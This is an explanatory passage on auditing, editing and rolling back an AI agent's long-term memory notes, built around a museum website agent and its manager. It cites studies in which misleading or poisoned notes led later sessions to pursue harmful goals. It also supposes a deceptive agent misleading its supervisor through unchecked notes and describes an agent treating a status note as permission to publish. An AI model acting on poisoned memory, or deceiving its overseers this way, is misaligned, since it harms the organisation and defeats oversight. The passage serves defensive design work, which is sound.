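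A language model could read all 400 notes at once and look for contradictions, missing sources and suspicious instructions. This is worth doing, but it could miss errors like the volunteer's opening hours, which look fine until someone compares them with the timetable. It can also miss deliberately misleading notes. Das, Tay and colleagues (*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, 2026) prompted models to pursue harmful goals. A later session carried out such a goal in 71% of runs without a review of the notes, and in 34% when another model reviewed them.

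The manager can use her 20 checks better by concentrating on notes that permit, order or forbid something with consequences, such as publishing a page, paying a bill or deleting a file. Suppose 40 of the 400 notes are of this kind, and they include 4 of the 8 false notes.

| How she chooses 20 notes | Chance of finding a false note that authorises action | Chance of finding another false note |
|---|---|---|
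| At random from all 400 | 19% | 19% |
| Only from the 40 that authorise action | 95% | 0% |
| 15 from those 40 and 5 from the rest | 86% | 5% |

The figures are invented, but the advantage doesn't depend on errors being unusually common among these notes. If only one of the 40 were false, she would have a 50% chance of finding it by checking 20 of them, but only a 5% chance if she checked 20 notes chosen at random from the whole collection.

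A few random checks are still useful. Without them, the supervisor would never learn how many errors are in the notes she doesn't otherwise check, and a deceptive agent could use those notes to mislead her.

It is also hard to predict which notes the agent will treat as permission to act. "Concert page finished" looked like a statement of fact, but in a later session the agent took it as permission to publish. To avoid guessing, the manager can have the agent list the notes it is relying on before it publishes, pays or deletes anything, and then check those notes.

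*MemLineage* (2026) describes a system that automates part of this. It records each note's source and any earlier notes the agent derived it from. It blocks a sensitive action if the reasons for it depend too heavily on information from outside. It would block a payment based on a stranger's email, even if the agent had since rewritten the email as a general lesson. But the brewery's approval also arrives by email from outside, so the museum would need a way for the manager to confirm it.

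### Letting the manager edit the notes

The experiments on sycophancy suggest that a supervisor should be able to correct the notes directly. The main risk is that she is wrong. If the manager misremembers the opening hours and changes a correct entry, the agent has no memory of its own to check the change against. A.V. can sometimes object, because he remembers his life before the infection. Deleting a true note can also make an agent worse at its task. One agent on the simulated island built far fewer towers after researchers removed its notes on making more cubes.

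Every edit also destroys evidence unless the program keeps the old version. If the agent publishes the wrong page on Thursday, the manager needs to know what its notes contained that day, before she corrected them. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore count the ability to restore earlier versions among the basic requirements for a safe memory in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*. They point out that this ability can conflict with deletion. If a visitor asks the museum to erase her address and someone later restores last month's notes, the address comes back.

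Deleting a false note may not undo its effects, because the agent may already have drawn other lessons from it. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which an agent repeatedly derived new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all. The manager can find the derived notes only if the agent or the program has recorded where each came from.

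She could instead delete all the notes from time to time and let the agent start again, which Redwood Research lists among its possible countermeasures. This would remove any gradual drift, but also everything useful the agent had learned about the website. Restoring a version from before the problem began would lose less, if she can tell when it began.

Her power to edit the notes is also a risk, because anyone who gets into her account can steer the agent. The program should record her changes as carefully as the agent's, with her name, the date and her reason. The agent should load only the corrected version, so that it doesn't act on the old one, and it shouldn't be able to reverse her correction. But it should be able to tell her that the correction looks wrong, for example if she has changed the closing time to five and the official timetable still lists it as four.
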